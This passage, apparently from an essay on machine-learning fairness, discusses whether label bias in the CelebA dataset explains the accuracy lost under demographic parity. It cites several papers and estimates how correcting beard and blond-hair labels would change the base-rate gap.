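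*Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) used simulated bias and found that fairness and accuracy could improve together when measuring accuracy against unbiased labels. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proved that an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier under certain kinds of bias, assuming the true base rates are equal across groups. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (Dutta, Wei and colleagues, 2020) argued that a conflict between the two in the observed data can disappear under an ideal distribution. A developer who relies on these results needs reason to believe that the real data are biased in the way the theory assumes.

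For "Attractive", that assumption is at least arguable, since the label records the taste of a few dozen people and there is no independent fact to check it against. That reasoning doesn't apply to hair colour and beards, because other people can check those labels against the photograph.

CelebA's beard labels contain many errors, and correcting them would reduce the accuracy lost to parity. If the error rates from the audit described earlier hold for men in general, the share of men with beards falls from 40% to about 25%. The base-rate gap shrinks by a similar amount, and with equal numbers of women and men, the minimum error under exact parity falls from 20% to about 12.5%. Most of the gap remains because women have beards far less often than men.

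Errors on blond hair are harder to assess because the boundary between blond and brown is vague. Labellers may call the same shade blond on a woman and brown on a man. A classifier that ignored sex would then disagree with some labels without being wrong about the hair. But for this bias to explain the whole base-rate gap, labellers would have to have missed about ten blond men for every one they labelled blond. Label bias might account for some of the measured loss, but only on borderline shades.
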